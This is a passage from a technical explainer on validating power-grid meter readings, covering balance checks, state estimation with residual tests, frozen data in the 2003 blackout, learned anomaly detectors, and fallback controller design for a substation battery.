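Real power readings can be added directly, but ammeter readings cannot. If one feeder draws 100 amperes in step with the voltage and another draws 100 amperes a sixth of a cycle later, the total is 173 amperes, because the two peaks don't coincide. A program that added the readings would expect 200 amperes and calculate that 27 were missing. An ordinary ammeter also shows the same 105 amperes whichever way the current transformer is installed, so comparing ammeter readings would not reveal the reversed meter.

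The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, uses the power balance as a routine alarm. Under the rules in its *TAC Report* (2021), software alerts operators when the measured power flowing into a busbar differs from the measured power flowing out by more than 5 MW or 5% of the largest line's normal rating, whichever is greater. ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2013) had already set the same limit. This limit suits lines that carry hundreds of megawatts, but a small substation needs a tighter one. At the three-feeder substation, a mismatch of 4.0 MW would not trigger an alert.

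### Clues in the size of the mismatch

A reversed meter produces a mismatch of twice the feeder's true load, because the total loses the 2.0 MW it should include and then another 2.0 MW that the meter subtracts. The software doesn't know the true load, but it can compare the mismatch with the reading:

| Fault on feeder C | Reading | Mismatch | Mismatch ÷ reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter reversed | −2.0 MW | 4.0 MW | −2 |
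| One current transformer reversed | 0.67 MW | 1.33 MW | 2 |
| One voltage transformer fuse blown | 1.33 MW | 0.67 MW | 0.5 |
| Transformer ratio doubled | 4.0 MW | −2.0 MW | −0.5 |
| Offset of 0.3 MW | 2.3 MW | −0.3 MW | Varies with the load |

One set of readings may still not identify the faulty meter. The mismatch of 4.0 MW equals the reading from feeder A, so it would also fit a meter on feeder A that reports half of a true load of 8.0 MW. Readings from a few more hours usually show which meter is wrong. If the load on feeder C rises to 2.5 MW while the others stay the same, the mismatch rises to 5.0 MW. If only feeder A's load changes, the mismatch stays at 4.0 MW, which rules out that error in feeder A's meter. The check fails if the three loads always rise and fall in proportion, because the mismatch then keeps a constant ratio to all of them.

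### Fitting all the readings at once

A real grid has many busbars, and most readings appear in several balances. State estimation combines them by looking for the grid condition that best fits all the readings together. The standard model is:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings and x is the state, the list of unknown true values. H describes what each meter would read in a given state if it were perfect, and e is the list of meter errors. For the substation, the state can simply be the three feeder loads. If the losses are known to be 0.2 MW, subtracting them from the substation reading leaves 9.0 MW for the feeders, and the model becomes four equations:

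4.0 = A + error

3.0 = B + error

−2.0 = C + error

9.0 = A + B + C + error

For a whole grid, the state is usually the size and phase angle of the voltage at every busbar. Power flows depend nonlinearly on these values, so the software solves a series of linear approximations, each starting from the previous result.

Weighted least squares chooses the state that minimises:

J = sum of (residual ÷ standard deviation of the meter's error)²

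A residual is a meter's reading minus the value that the fitted state implies. Dividing each residual by the standard deviation of the meter's error gives accurate meters more influence on the fit. Operators can also reduce the influence of doubtful readings, as ERCOT does when the sender has marked a value as suspect.

Suppose every meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 MW. (In the earlier balance rule, 0.1 MW was the largest possible error.) The best fit divides the mismatch of 4.0 MW equally among the four readings, since four residuals of 1.0 add only 4 to the sum of squares, whereas a single residual of 4.0 adds 16:

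| Meter | Reading | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder A | 4.0 MW | 5.0 MW | −1.0 MW |
| Feeder B | 3.0 MW | 4.0 MW | −1.0 MW |
| Feeder C | −2.0 MW | −1.0 MW | −1.0 MW |
| Substation, less losses | 9.0 MW | 8.0 MW | 1.0 MW |

Every estimate is wrong, although three of the four meters are working. The fit has moved part of feeder C's error onto feeders A and B, which now appear to use 1 MW more than they do. The estimated total is 1 MW too low, which puts it exactly at the threshold below which the battery controller starts charging. State estimation is therefore an unsafe way to clean data unless the software also tests the residuals.

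### Detecting a fault without locating it

Each residual in this fit is 10 times the meter's standard deviation, so J is 4 × 10², or 400. The fit has four readings and three unknowns, which leaves one spare reading. If all the meters were working and their errors followed a normal distribution, J would follow the chi-square distribution for one spare reading and exceed 6.63 only 1% of the time. A value of 400 is therefore overwhelming evidence of a fault.

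With one spare reading, this chi-square test is equivalent to the balance rule. J is the squared mismatch divided by 0.04, the sum of the four meters' variances, so the threshold of 6.63 corresponds to a mismatch of about 0.5 MW. If readings arrive every 15 minutes, the 1% threshold produces about one false alarm a day.

The next step is to find the faulty meter. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) separates the two tasks: the chi-square test detects that bad data exist, and the largest normalised residual identifies which reading is bad. A normalised residual is the residual divided by its own standard deviation, which is smaller than the meter's because the fit moves towards each reading. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) gives the formula for the residuals' covariance matrix:

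Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ

R holds the variances of the meter errors, and the diagonal of Ω holds the variances of the residuals. At the substation, each residual has a variance of 0.0025, which gives a standard deviation of 0.05 MW, so all four normalised residuals are 1.0 ÷ 0.05, or 20. A common threshold is 3, so 20 is again far beyond what random errors could explain, but it is the same for every meter.

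Leaving out one reading at a time shows why. The remaining three always fit perfectly:

| Reading left out | Value that the others imply | Load on feeder C | Does any load break the sign rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | 5.2 MW | −2.0 MW | Yes |
| Feeder A | 8.0 MW | −2.0 MW | Yes |
| Feeder B | 7.0 MW | −2.0 MW | Yes |
| Feeder C | 2.0 MW | 2.0 MW | No |

The statistics don't distinguish between the four rows, but only the last is possible under the sign rule, because feeder C has no generation. The constraint engine reached the same answer by finding the reading that two contradictions had in common.

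It makes sense to apply the sign rule first. According to the 2020 survey, software can remove some bad data, such as negative voltage magnitudes, before estimation. With the −2.0 MW reading removed, the fit gives the correct loads, but no spare reading is left to test them.

If feeder C's meter reads 0.67 MW, the sign rule doesn't help, because a load of 5.33 MW on feeder A or 4.33 MW on feeder B would explain the mismatch just as well as 2.0 MW on feeder C.

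### A second meter on feeder C

Another meter on feeder C would break the tie. Suppose it has its own instrument transformers and reads 2.0 MW while the old one reads −2.0 MW. There are now five readings for three unknowns, and the fit becomes:

| Meter | Reading | Estimate | Residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder A | 4.0 MW | 4.57 MW | −0.57 MW | 10.7 |
| Feeder B | 3.0 MW | 3.57 MW | −0.57 MW | 10.7 |
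| Feeder C, old meter | −2.0 MW | 0.29 MW | −2.29 MW | 30.2 |
| Feeder C, new meter | 2.0 MW | 0.29 MW | 1.71 MW | 22.7 |
| Substation, less losses | 9.0 MW | 8.43 MW | 0.57 MW | 10.7 |

The old meter has the largest normalised residual. All five residuals are far above the threshold of 3, though, so a program that discarded every reading over the threshold would discard all five. The usual procedure removes only the reading with the largest normalised residual, repeats the fit and tests again. Here, removing the old meter's reading leaves four that agree exactly.

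The software can correct the reading instead of removing it. With these five meters, 4/7 of an error in the old meter appears in its own residual, and the rest moves the estimate. Dividing the residual of −2.29 MW by 4/7 gives an error of −4.0 MW, and subtracting that from the reading gives 2.0 MW.

*Modelling Power Network* (2017) used the same approach on a simulated network of 20 nodes, introducing errors 10 times the ordinary noise at one node and then another. The gap between the measured and estimated values typically becomes much larger at the node with the error, so the software can discard the faulty measurement. According to the paper, the error has to be large compared with the noise, because otherwise the two can't be told apart.

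The procedure can go wrong when several readings are false together. Suppose the utility connects the new meter to the same reversed current transformers as the old one, so that both read −2.0 MW. Their normalised residuals are 7.6, while those of the three correct readings are 21.4. The software would remove a correct reading, such as feeder A's, and the rest would then fit perfectly with a load of 8.0 MW on feeder A and −2.0 MW on feeder C. The turbine controls in Florida had the same weakness, because three transducers shared one failed voltage transformer. At the substation, the sign rule would still reject both false readings.

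*Distributed Robust Power System State Estimation* (2012) notes that the largest-residual test is meant to identify a single bad reading, and that operators repeat it to handle several. The paper also describes an alternative that squares small residuals but gives large ones less weight, so one very wrong reading affects the fit less. With a suitable setting, this method is still 95% as efficient as ordinary least squares when all the data are good.

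Minimising the sum of the residuals' absolute values, instead of their squares, assigns the whole 4.0 MW error to the old meter when one of the five meters is reversed, and so estimates every load correctly. With two reversed meters, this method estimates −2.0 MW for feeder C, because that value disagrees with only one reading instead of two. With the original four meters, it has no unique answer, since every way of dividing the mismatch among them gives the same total of 4.0 MW.

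### Readings with no backup

If the substation meter fails, only the three feeder meters remain to estimate the three unknown loads. The fit then reproduces all three meter readings exactly, whatever they are, so J is zero whether feeder C reads 2.0 MW, −2.0 MW or 2,000 MW.

Sou, Sandberg and Johansson (2012), in *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks*, call a measurement critical if losing it would leave part of the grid's state undetermined. Tests on residuals cannot show whether a critical measurement is wrong. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) describes the same limit in industrial processes, where every statistical test for gross errors needs redundant data.

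Two measurements form a critical pair if the grid's state can still be calculated after removing either one, but not after removing both. An error in one of them is detectable, but it is impossible to tell from the residuals which of the two is wrong. With the original four meters at the substation, every pair is critical, which is why all the normalised residuals were equal.

The second meter on feeder C solves this only for feeder C. If the electrician had reversed the meter on feeder A instead, that meter would read −4.0 MW, and the normalised residuals for feeder A, feeder B and the substation would all be 42.8. The utility would have to add more meters elsewhere to locate a fault in any of these three meters from residuals alone.

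A large grid has so many possible combinations of measurements that weak points are hard to find. Sou and colleagues simplify the search by looking for ways to cut the network in two while losing as few measurements as possible. A planner can use the results to decide where a new meter would help most, or which meters the grid could do without.

Under ERCOT's 2013 standard, certain substations that serve no load should have "N-1 redundancy", meaning that a flow remains observable after the loss of any single pair of real and reactive power measurements. This removes critical measurements but may leave critical pairs, so a single error can be detected but not always traced to the faulty measurement. The definition excludes failures of a substation's communication path, which can cut off many meters at once.

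### Readings that agree but are false

A set of readings can satisfy every balance equation and still be wrong. The simplest case is an old snapshot. Suppose the link to the substation fails at five in the morning, when the feeders are using 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 MW and the losses are 0.1 MW. The database keeps these values and the substation's reading of 6.1 MW. By evening actual demand has risen to 9.0 MW, but the mismatch and J are still zero. The battery controller calculates a demand of 6.0 MW, starts charging and overloads the transformer.

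The readings passed the check because they were correct at five in the morning, and correct readings from a single moment satisfy Kirchhoff's law even when they are reused in the evening. Detecting the problem requires information from outside the snapshot. Timestamps provide it if each one records when the meter took the measurement. The battery can also provide it if it reports over a separate link, but only once it starts charging, when the overload has already begun. Its reading then changes by 2.0 MW while the substation's stays at 6.1 MW, so the balance fails.

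People miss frozen data too. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Earlier that afternoon, two servers had failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the paper charts recording the system's load and the flows on important lines kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed. A few charts wired directly to their instruments kept working, but they mostly showed frequency, which gave the operators little useful information about the lines.

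Quality flags reduce the risk only if somebody sets them correctly. ERCOT has a code for values that are out of date because communication failed, and its 2013 standard gives such values less weight. But it counts manually entered values as good quality, so an old manual entry could keep its full weight.

A shared fault can also produce consistent errors. Suppose the utility had put the substation meter on the busbar side of the transformer, where it shared a voltage transformer with the feeder meters. If one of the voltage transformer's fuses blew, all four meters would read a third too low. The feeders would appear to use 2.67, 2.0 and 1.33 MW, which add up to exactly the 6.0 MW that the substation meter would show. The actual substation meter is on the high-voltage side, so it would still read 9.2 MW, and the mismatch would expose the fault.

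Falsified data can be mutually consistent and pass residual tests, as *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) notes.

### When the network model is wrong

A residual is the difference between a reading and the value a model predicts, so a large residual can also mean that the model is wrong. For example, two parallel lines together deliver 9.0 MW, and one has half the impedance of the other, perhaps because the utility rebuilt it. Power divides in inverse proportion to impedance, so that line carries 6.0 MW and the other 3.0 MW. The utility's records list the lines as identical, so the model predicts 4.5 MW on each. A meter on each line and one for the total all read correctly, but both line readings differ from the model by 1.5 MW.

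The best fit to the utility's model is 4.5 MW on each line. If the meters again have a standard deviation of 0.1 MW, J is 450, and the normalised residuals are 16.4 for both line meters and zero for the total. Suppose the software removes the reading of 6.0 MW. The other two readings are still inconsistent under the wrong model, so the software may remove the reading of 3.0 MW next. With only the total left, every test passes. The estimate is now 4.5 MW for a line that carries 6.0 MW. If that line is rated at 5 MW, the software has discarded a correct reading, the only one that showed the overload.

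An error in the grid model often shows up as a pattern across several measurements. A wrong line parameter affects every measurement that depends on it, whereas a faulty meter tends to stand out alone. *High Impedance Fault Detection Through Quasi-Static State Estimation* (2022) uses this difference in a method that flags a line as suspect when the flow readings at both ends and the power readings at both connected busbars exceed the threshold.

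That pattern is not always visible. *Circuit-theoretic Joint Parameter-State Estimation* (2024) cites evidence that wrong parameters may not show up in the residuals, and that the largest residual may not be at the location of the error. In the example of the parallel lines, a utility that metered only the total flow would get a perfect fit even though its estimate for each line was wrong.

Unrecorded switching has a similar effect. *Diagnosis of Anomaly in the Dynamic State Estimator of a Power System* (2018) simulated false measurements and, separately, a network change that was missing from the estimator's model. The residuals exceeded the threshold in both cases, although every measurement was correct in the second.

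If the disagreement is large enough, the estimator finds no solution, so there are no residuals to test. This happened on the day of the 2003 blackout. At 14:02, the Stuart-Atlanta line touched a tree and tripped. The task force's simulations showed that the outage had no significant effect on power flows in FirstEnergy's area. It mattered only because it contributed to the failure of the state estimator at MISO, the organisation that monitored reliability across much of the Midwest. As a result, MISO could not fully identify the danger in Ohio until 16:04. At the time, some companies updated the shared record of line outages only once a day.

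A false reading can also keep an estimator from converging. *Anomaly Detection in Power Grids via Context-Agnostic Learning* (Park and Pandey, 2024) cites a case published by NERC in which incorrect power readings did this to a transmission operator's estimator.

One remedy is to treat switch positions as unknowns and estimate them together with the voltages. *Simultaneous Robust State Estimation, Topology Error Processing, and Outage Detection* (2021) does this for local distribution networks, where most of the data come from smart meters. In its hardest simulated case, 40 combined smart-meter readings were wrong by 60%, on top of ordinary meter errors of 10%, yet the estimated voltages were within 0.9% of the true values. The small error is less impressive than it sounds because voltages in a healthy network stay within a narrow range, but the result shows that bad load data need not ruin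 the voltage estimate.

### Adding history and learned models

The tests so far use only one set of readings. When that set leaves several meters that could be wrong, earlier readings can help identify the faulty one. If the balance held at 11:45, and at noon feeder C's reading falls from 2.0 to −2.0 MW while the other three barely change, the meter on feeder C is probably the faulty one. This works only if the meter was right before. If the electrician installed it backwards, there is no earlier correct reading to compare.

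*Moving-Horizon State Estimation for Power Networks and Synchronous Generators* (2022) estimates the grid's state from a window of recent data and uses the largest-residual test to remove bad readings. Longer histories are harder to use because flows also change for legitimate reasons, such as a rise in demand or a line out for maintenance. A detector that learned only each flow's usual range would raise many false alarms.

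Park and Pandey deal with this by converting each flow to what it would have been under fixed reference conditions. Suppose half of any extra load at a busbar normally arrives through a particular line, and the load is 11 MW compared with 9 MW in the reference case. If the line carries 5.5 MW, the corrected flow is:

5.5 + 0.5 × (9 − 11) = 4.5 MW

A second calculation corrects the flows for known switching, so that flows from different days can be compared. The software then estimates their normal spread, giving more weight to times when the network layout was similar. Park and Pandey report that the method was more accurate than two earlier ones in simulations of networks with up to 2,383 nodes.

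The method's correction relies on the current loads, so a false load reading would make a correct flow look abnormal. Park and Pandey acknowledge that several coordinated measurement errors can look the same as an unrecorded change in the network, and that telling them apart needs further work.

Other researchers train neural networks to recognise inconsistent readings. Jabbari Zideh and Solanki (2023), in *Physics-Informed Convolutional Autoencoder for Cyber Anomaly Detection in Power Distribution Grids*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct normal data, so that it reconstructs abnormal data badly. They added a penalty for violating the equation that connects power to voltage and current:

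real power = voltage × current × cosine of the angle between them

They also calculate the violation for each new reading and add it to the anomaly score. On a small simulated grid, this version found 97.5% of the altered data, compared with 50% for the one without physics.

The equation relating voltage, current and power compares quantities at the same place, so it does not replace a balance across several meters. If an electrician reverses the current transformers on a feeder, the measured current shifts by half a cycle and the calculated power changes sign, but the voltage, current and power readings still satisfy the equation exactly.

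*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) adds rules about closed loops in the network. The differences in voltage angle around any loop must add up to zero, just as the climbs and descents cancel out on a walk that ends where it began. In simulations of four transmission grids with 14 to 118 busbars, learning combined with these rules separated normal from falsified data better than learning alone. The rules would not help at the three-feeder substation, because its feeders branch out without forming a loop.

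Graph neural networks build the grid's layout into the model by passing information only between connected points. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that these neural networks, when constrained by the power-flow equations, can learn from imperfect measurements and outperform traditional methods that assume ideal data. It also says the main open problem is guaranteeing their performance when the grid model is wrong, the data are bad or conditions differ from those in training.

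Most of these learned detectors were built to find attacks. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* criticises earlier surveys for concentrating on attacks and neglecting sensor malfunctions and other ordinary failures. Jabbari Zideh and Solanki, for example, altered readings by at most 5%, and it is unclear how their detector would respond to a meter that had been connected backwards since it was installed.

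## What the system does after a check fails

When the constraint engine rejects feeder C's reading of −2.0 MW, the battery controller still has to decide whether to charge, and that decision depends on what the software uses in place of the reading. Designers have to settle this in advance, because a controller that acts every few minutes can't wait for engineers to discuss a fault.

### A state machine for feeder C

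A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few listed states and moves between them only under written conditions. It suits this job because it forces the designer to write down how each response ends as well as how it begins. Suppose the control centre collects the readings once a minute. A plan for feeder C might look like this:

| Response | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
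| Discard the reading | It fails a hard check | The engine chooses a replacement |
| Hold the last good value | That value is less than 3 minutes old | The next reading passes, or the value is 3 minutes old |
| Substitute an estimate | The held value has expired and the other meters pass their checks | Feeder C's readings have matched the estimate for 30 minutes, or another meter fails |
| Restrict the controller | The best estimate could be wrong by more than 0.5 MW | The estimate improves, or an hour passes |
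| Switch to a fallback controller | The restriction has lasted an hour, or the main controller cannot work with estimates | The main controller's inputs have all passed for 30 minutes |
| Hand over to an operator | The fallback controller's inputs fail too, or the system has switched three times in a day | The operator restores automatic control |

The times and limits are choices for this substation, and another utility would set its own. The 30-minute condition should count only minutes when the estimated load on feeder C is large enough to reveal a reversed meter, say above 0.5 MW. During a power cut on the feeder, a reversed meter reads zero, which passes both the sign rule and the balance.

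### Discarding, holding and estimating

Discarding a reading works only if the rest of the software can handle the gap. A program that adds up the feeder meters and skips the missing one counts feeder C as zero, so it overloads the transformer just as clipping the reading would. The engine has to pass the value on as "missing", and the controller needs a rule for missing values.

Discarding a reading also assumes that the check has identified the faulty one. When feeder C reads 0.67 MW, the balance fails, but any of the four meters could be at fault. The software can still act safely by basing charging decisions on the higher estimate of transformer load. The feeder meters imply 7.87 MW and the substation meter shows 9.2 MW, so it should use 9.2 MW. If the substation meter is the faulty one, the battery only misses some charging.

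Holding the last good value relies on the quantity changing slowly. If the load on feeder C rises by 0.1 MW a minute and the software holds the value at 2.0 MW, the error after 15 minutes is 1.5 MW. By then the feeder uses 3.5 MW and the transformer carries 10.7 MW, having passed its 10 MW rating after eight minutes. The controller still calculates a demand of 9.0 MW and leaves the battery idle. The battery should be discharging at 2 MW, which would reduce the load on the transformer to 8.7 MW. Limiting the hold to three minutes would keep the error at or below 0.3 MW.

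If the software holds the last accepted value after a check fails, that value may also be wrong. A meter that drifts slowly keeps passing the check until it crosses the limit, so the held value is close to the worst the check would accept. Holding suits a lost message or a brief spike, because the value just before the fault was probably correct.

An estimate from the balance equation follows the load as it changes. After the same 15 minutes it gives:

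C = 10.7 − 4.0 − 3.0 − 0.2 − 0 = 3.5 MW

This assumes that the other three meters, the battery reading and the loss figure are right, and the balance can no longer test that assumption. Adding the estimate to the readings from feeders A and B gives the substation reading minus losses and battery charging, whatever A and B are, so the calculated demand now depends on the substation meter. If that meter freezes at 9.2 MW, the controller will calculate a demand of 9.0 MW for as long as the battery stays idle. The engine should therefore report the balance as "unknown" while the estimate is in use.

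The estimate also needs to stay labeled as an estimate in the database. Otherwise, engineers may later train a controller on records in which the meter readings seem to balance perfectly during every fault.

### Restricting or replacing the controller

A restricted controller may issue only commands that are safe for every load the remaining readings allow. For charging, the limit is:

permitted charging = transformer rating − highest possible load

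If a fresh substation reading is 9.2 MW, accurate to within 0.1 MW, the load could be as high as 9.3 MW and the battery may charge at up to 0.7 MW. If that reading is five minutes old and the total load can rise by 0.1 MW a minute, the load could be as high as 9.8 MW and the charging limit falls to 0.2 MW. After seven minutes, the charging limit reaches zero. This gradual reduction disturbs the grid less than a sudden stop would.

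A restriction protects against one danger but may create another. A battery kept from charging all day will be empty in the evening. If the feeders then use 11.0 MW, the transformer carries 11.2 MW with no power from the battery, and the restriction has only postponed the overload. The plan therefore limits the restriction to an hour.

A fallback controller replaces the main one with something simpler and better understood. For this battery, it can ignore the feeder meters and use only the substation meter and the battery's own power:

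load without the battery = substation − battery charging

The fallback charges the battery at full power when this load is below 7.5 MW, discharges it when the load is above 10 MW, and otherwise leaves it idle. With the meter on feeder C reversed, the result is 9.2 MW, so the battery correctly stays idle. The fallback uses no forecast and will earn less from the battery than a good learned controller, but anyone can work out in advance what it will do.

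The fallback loses that advantage if nobody maintains it. If the utility enlarges the battery to 4 MW but updates only the main controller, the fallback still uses the threshold of 7.5 MW, which was safe for a 2 MW battery. The transformer's load can then rise to 11.5 MW as soon as the fallback takes over. Because the fallback runs for only a few hours a year, it needs regular tests to find mistakes that ordinary operation will not reveal.

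Above all, the fallback must not depend on the sensor whose failure triggered it. A fallback that also added up the feeder meters would calculate the same 5.0 MW and order the same charging, however simple it was.

The two controllers can depend on the same equipment even if they don't share a meter. The substation meter has its own instrument transformers, but it may send its readings through the same remote terminal unit and link as the feeder meters. If the link fails, both controllers lose their inputs. A last resort should need no readings, such as a timetable that charges the battery slowly in the small hours. The timetable has to be stored in the battery's own control unit, since the failed link probably carried the commands too. It relies on a working clock and on customers keeping their usual habits, so it is suitable for a few days of repairs but not for a whole season.

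### Handing over to an operator

Handing over to a person assumes that they are free, have enough time and have information the software lacks. During the 2019 Florida oscillation, staff were present throughout and still needed 18 minutes to stop the turbine.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. False alarms add to their workload and can lead to further mistakes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which wrote the document with partner agencies from the US and six other countries, recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as voltage readings, temperature sensors and their own senses.

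On feeder C, a technician at the substation could read a separate ammeter. It would show about 105 amperes, or roughly 2 MW, and this power must be flowing towards the customers because nothing on the feeder generates power. The operator can ask for this check only if the alarm identifies the doubtful meter. A useful alarm would also show the rule that failed, the value now in use, what the battery is doing and how long the operator has to act, which is eight minutes if the load is rising by 0.1 MW a minute from 9.2 MW.

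### Why stopping is not always safe

A grid can't be made safe by cutting the power, as a factory robot usually can, because customers go on using electricity and something has to supply it at every moment. Suppose the feeders use 11.0 MW on a cold evening and the battery discharges at 2 MW, so that the transformer carries 9.2 MW. If a failed check stops the battery, the transformer carries 11.2 MW, the same overload that charging by mistake caused on the quieter day.

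"Stop" is also ambiguous, since it may mean going to zero power, keeping the last command or disconnecting from the grid. A battery that keeps its last command may go on charging while the load rises towards the transformer's limit. Disconnecting a whole feeder protects the transformer but leaves the customers without electricity.

The risk grows when many devices run the same software. If a thousand 2 MW batteries were discharging and all dropped to zero after the same corrupted message, the grid would lose 2,000 MW at once, more than the 1,178 MW of solar power lost during the Blue Cut fire. If each battery instead reduced its output over ten minutes, the loss would be 200 MW a minute, and other power plants would have time to respond.

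### Switching back and forth

A response can remove the symptom that triggered it, so that the system recovers, repeats the original action and fails again. Suppose the battery's power reading always arrives one minute late, and a program that ignores timestamps stops the battery whenever the balance check fails. The controller starts charging at 2 MW. A minute later, the substation meter includes the 2 MW but the battery reading is still zero, so the balance is out by 2 MW and the program stops the battery. The late reading then causes an error in the other direction for one more minute. After that, the balance holds, so the program allows the battery to run again and the controller restarts charging.

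Each cycle takes three minutes, so there are 20 starts an hour even though every meter is accurate. Each start shifts the voltage, which may make a tap changer move and wear its contacts, and may cause other nearby controllers to react. The Florida turbine went through a similar but much faster cycle because closing its valves removed the imbalance that had made them close.

Requiring two failures in a row before stopping the battery would end its cycle. By the second minute the delayed reading is up to date and the balance holds, so the program never stops the battery. The program would also respond to real faults one minute later. For faults that last longer, the exit condition should be harder to meet than the entry condition, which is why the plan includes the 30 minutes. The limit of three switches a day stops any cycles that nobody foresaw.

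When the main controller takes over again, it should start from the battery's present command and move gradually to its own, because two correctly working controllers may issue different commands. If the main controller carries a forecast from step to step, the system must update that forecast before the controller resumes. Otherwise the controller will use a forecast from before the fault, which may be based on the false reading.

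### Why an action check cannot replace an input check

A designer might hope to skip all this by testing each command just before the battery carries it out. The test for charging at 2 MW is simple: predict the load on the transformer and refuse if it exceeds 10 MW. With the meter on feeder C reversed, the result depends on which readings go into the prediction:

| Source of the load figure | Predicted load on the transformer | Decision |
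|---|---|---|
| Feeder meters | 4.0 + 3.0 − 2.0 + 0.2 + 2.0 = 7.2 MW | Allow |
| Substation meter | 9.2 + 2.0 = 11.2 MW | Refuse |

The command, the limit and the physics are the same in both rows. A check that repairs commands instead of refusing them, such as Bahi and Masrur's, has the same dependence.

A safety margin helps only with small errors. A check that uses the feeder meters would need a margin of more than 2.8 MW to refuse the command. With all the meters working, that margin would prevent charging at full power whenever the feeders use more than 5.0 MW. In the earlier example they used 6.0 MW even at five in the morning, so the battery could hardly ever charge at full power.

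*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives an example of an action check with a margin for an office building, using illustrative figures that do not come from an experiment. Software agents propose to reduce cooling on a summer afternoon, and a thermal model predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5°C. The check adds a margin of 1.0°C and rejects the plan because the total, 28.5°C, exceeds the absolute limit of 28°C. For a revised plan with some cooling in advance, the model predicts 26.9°C. The check accepts this plan because the temperature with the margin is 27.9°C, which is below the limit.

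The margin in that example comes from the model's own recent prediction errors, which the software reviews every week. This is a sensible way to allow for an imperfect model, but it cannot allow for a new sensor fault, such as reversed wiring. Ghoroghi acknowledges that sensor drift and calibration errors affect the check and may lead it to block a safe action or permit a harmful one. The proposed remedy is to log the model version, calibration dates and past errors, so that people can contest a decision. This would help after a wrong refusal, but after a wrong approval people could only use the log to explain an overload that had already happened.

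*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) makes the general argument that a check gives no independent assurance if it relies on the same evidence as the agent that proposed the action.

The problem also affects attempts to prove that a controller is safe. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists balancing energy grids as one possible demonstration. The agency's grid project, SAGEflex, coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries through many learning agents. According to the University of Oxford, the project will produce rigorous safety specifications, a graded set of test problems and a software platform for comparing designs.

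Neither ARIA nor Oxford states what these guarantees assume about sensor readings, though any such guarantee must assume something about them. For example, a proof that a command cannot overload the transformer might assume that the transformer now carries 5.2 MW. If the true load is 9.2 MW, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to this transformer. A safety specification for the grid should therefore state which readings have to be correct and how large their errors may be. Constraint engines could then test part of that assumption while the controller runs.

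ARIA itself may not study the question much further. In May 2026 it refocused the programme on cybersecurity, and it has dropped the second phase of work on physical systems such as grids. First-phase projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may receive extensions.

### A state estimator without its trigger

On the day of the 2003 blackout, MISO lost its state estimator because of an outdated grid model, got it back, and then lost it again because nobody returned it to automatic operation. MISO normally ran the estimator every five minutes. It used the results for contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if a particular line or power plant failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon:

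| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimator's solution disagrees too much with the measurements |
| 13:00 | An analyst corrects the model and gets a good solution |
| 13:07 | The contingency analysis also succeeds |
| About 14:40 | Staff discover that the estimator has not been running automatically; they switch the trigger back on, but the estimator fails to solve |
| 15:09 | An engineer suspects the Stuart-Atlanta line; the operator says, wrongly, that it is in service |
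| About 15:29 | The operator calls the neighbouring grid organisation, PJM, to check, and learns that the line has tripped |
| 15:41 | The contingency analysis succeeds again |
| 16:04 | Both tools are back in full automatic operation |
| 16:06 | The loss of another line starts the uncontrollable cascade |

The first failure occurred because the model showed a 230 kV line as connected when it was out of service. MISO had not yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the line's status. To find the fault, the analyst turned off the five-minute trigger. After fixing the model, he forgot to turn it on again and went to lunch.

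MISO's estimator was therefore working but not running for about an hour and a half. A large generating unit near Cleveland shut down at 13:31, and the Stuart-Atlanta line tripped at 14:02. With the trigger on, the estimator would probably have failed within minutes of the second event, and staff could have started looking for the cause half an hour earlier. The analyst had in effect put the system in manual mode with nothing to return it to automatic. A watchdog timer, which raises an alarm when a program has not reported for a set time, would have gone off by about 13:15.

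The delay after 15:09 shows a weakness of handing over to people. The engineer had identified the right line, but the operator's information was wrong, so the engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to solve a model that had the line in service. The measurements were correct, and the phone call that settled the matter could have been made before that attempt.

MISO still regarded both tools as under development that August, and their failure did not start the blackout. The task force gives more weight to computer failures at FirstEnergy and to lines that touched trees. But without the tools, MISO could not warn that losing one more major line would overload others. By about 15:46, the companies involved were beginning to understand the danger, but nobody took the only step that might still have prevented the blackout, which was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron.

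### What the rules require

NERC lists the blackout report among the documents it considered when drafting *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010-1), its standard on real-time data. The standard requires each transmission operator and balancing authority to have a procedure with criteria for judging the quality of its real-time data, a way to show that quality to its system operators, and steps for working with data suppliers to resolve problems. British Columbia made the standard mandatory in October 2020. The US edition is TOP-010-1(i).

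The standard does not prescribe particular checks. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of data the criteria may flag: values outside a set range, values that have not changed or updated within a set time, manual entries, and data that something else has marked as suspect. A range check would catch a reading of 2,000 MW on feeder C, but it would catch −2.0 MW only if the range's lower limit were near zero, and it would accept 0.67 MW. A utility could therefore satisfy the standard without comparing one meter with another.

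The suggested responses are close to those in the state machine. An operator may notify the supplier of the data, correct its own data, change to another source, or enter a value by hand and update it as necessary. Entering a value by hand is a form of holding a value, and it carries the same risk if the operator gets busy and the load keeps rising.

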